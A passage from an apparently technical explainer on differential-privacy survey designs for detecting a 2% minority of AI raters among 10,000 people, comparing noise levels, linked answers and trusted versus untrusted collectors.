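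This could help minorities whom AI models misjudge, but it also means asking them more questions, so the people who gain the most accuracy may also lose the most privacy. A cap on each person's total ε would limit that loss.

### A survey of 10,000 people

Suppose a developer can survey 10,000 people and must detect a minority of 2%. As before, people in the minority pick answer A with probability 0.9, and everyone else picks it with probability 0.2. Unlinked answers would show only the overall share for A, which is 21.4%.

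With three linked answers per person, about 224 people would pick A every time, compared with 98 if everyone had the same 21.4% chance of picking it. Detecting this gap of 126 people 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires it to be about 3.3 times the typical error in the count.

| Design | Guarantee for each rater | Typical error | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 10 people | 12.8 |
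| Collector adds noise to the four totals | ε = 1 | 10 people | 12.3 |
| Collector adds noise to the four totals | ε = 0.1 | 30 people | 4.2 |
| Device randomizes the tally | ε = 3 | 27 people | 4.7 |
| Device randomizes the tally | ε = 1 | 127 people | 1.0 |
| Device randomizes each answer at ε = 1 | ε = 3 | 121 people | 1.0 |

A test that also used pairs of answers would raise the last figure to about 1.6, which is still too low.

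If raters trust the collector, the developer could ask 8,000 people once and the other 2,000 five times, instead of asking everyone three times. The five questions would be worded differently so that people don't just repeat their answers. In the group of 2,000, about 50 people would pick A at least four times, compared with 17 if there were no minority. With noise at ε = 1 on the totals, this gap would be 5.6 times the typical error. The estimated size of the minority would be 2% give or take 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 points from asking all 10,000 people three times. This design is the better choice, provided the collector deletes the individual records once it has the totals. It links the answers of only a fifth of the participants, though those people reveal more about themselves.

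If raters don't trust the collector, all 10,000 should answer three times, and each rater's device should randomize the tally of those answers at ε = 3, preferably with shuffling. This design can cover only one topic. Splitting the privacy budget among ten topics would leave ε = 0.3 for each, far too little to detect the minority. A trusted collector with three answers per topic from all 10,000 raters could cover ten topics at ε = 0.1 each and still meet the target.

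Neither design could show where the minority lives. If the 2,000 people who answer five times were split equally among 50 regions, each region would have 40 of them, and on average fewer than one of those 40 would belong to the minority.
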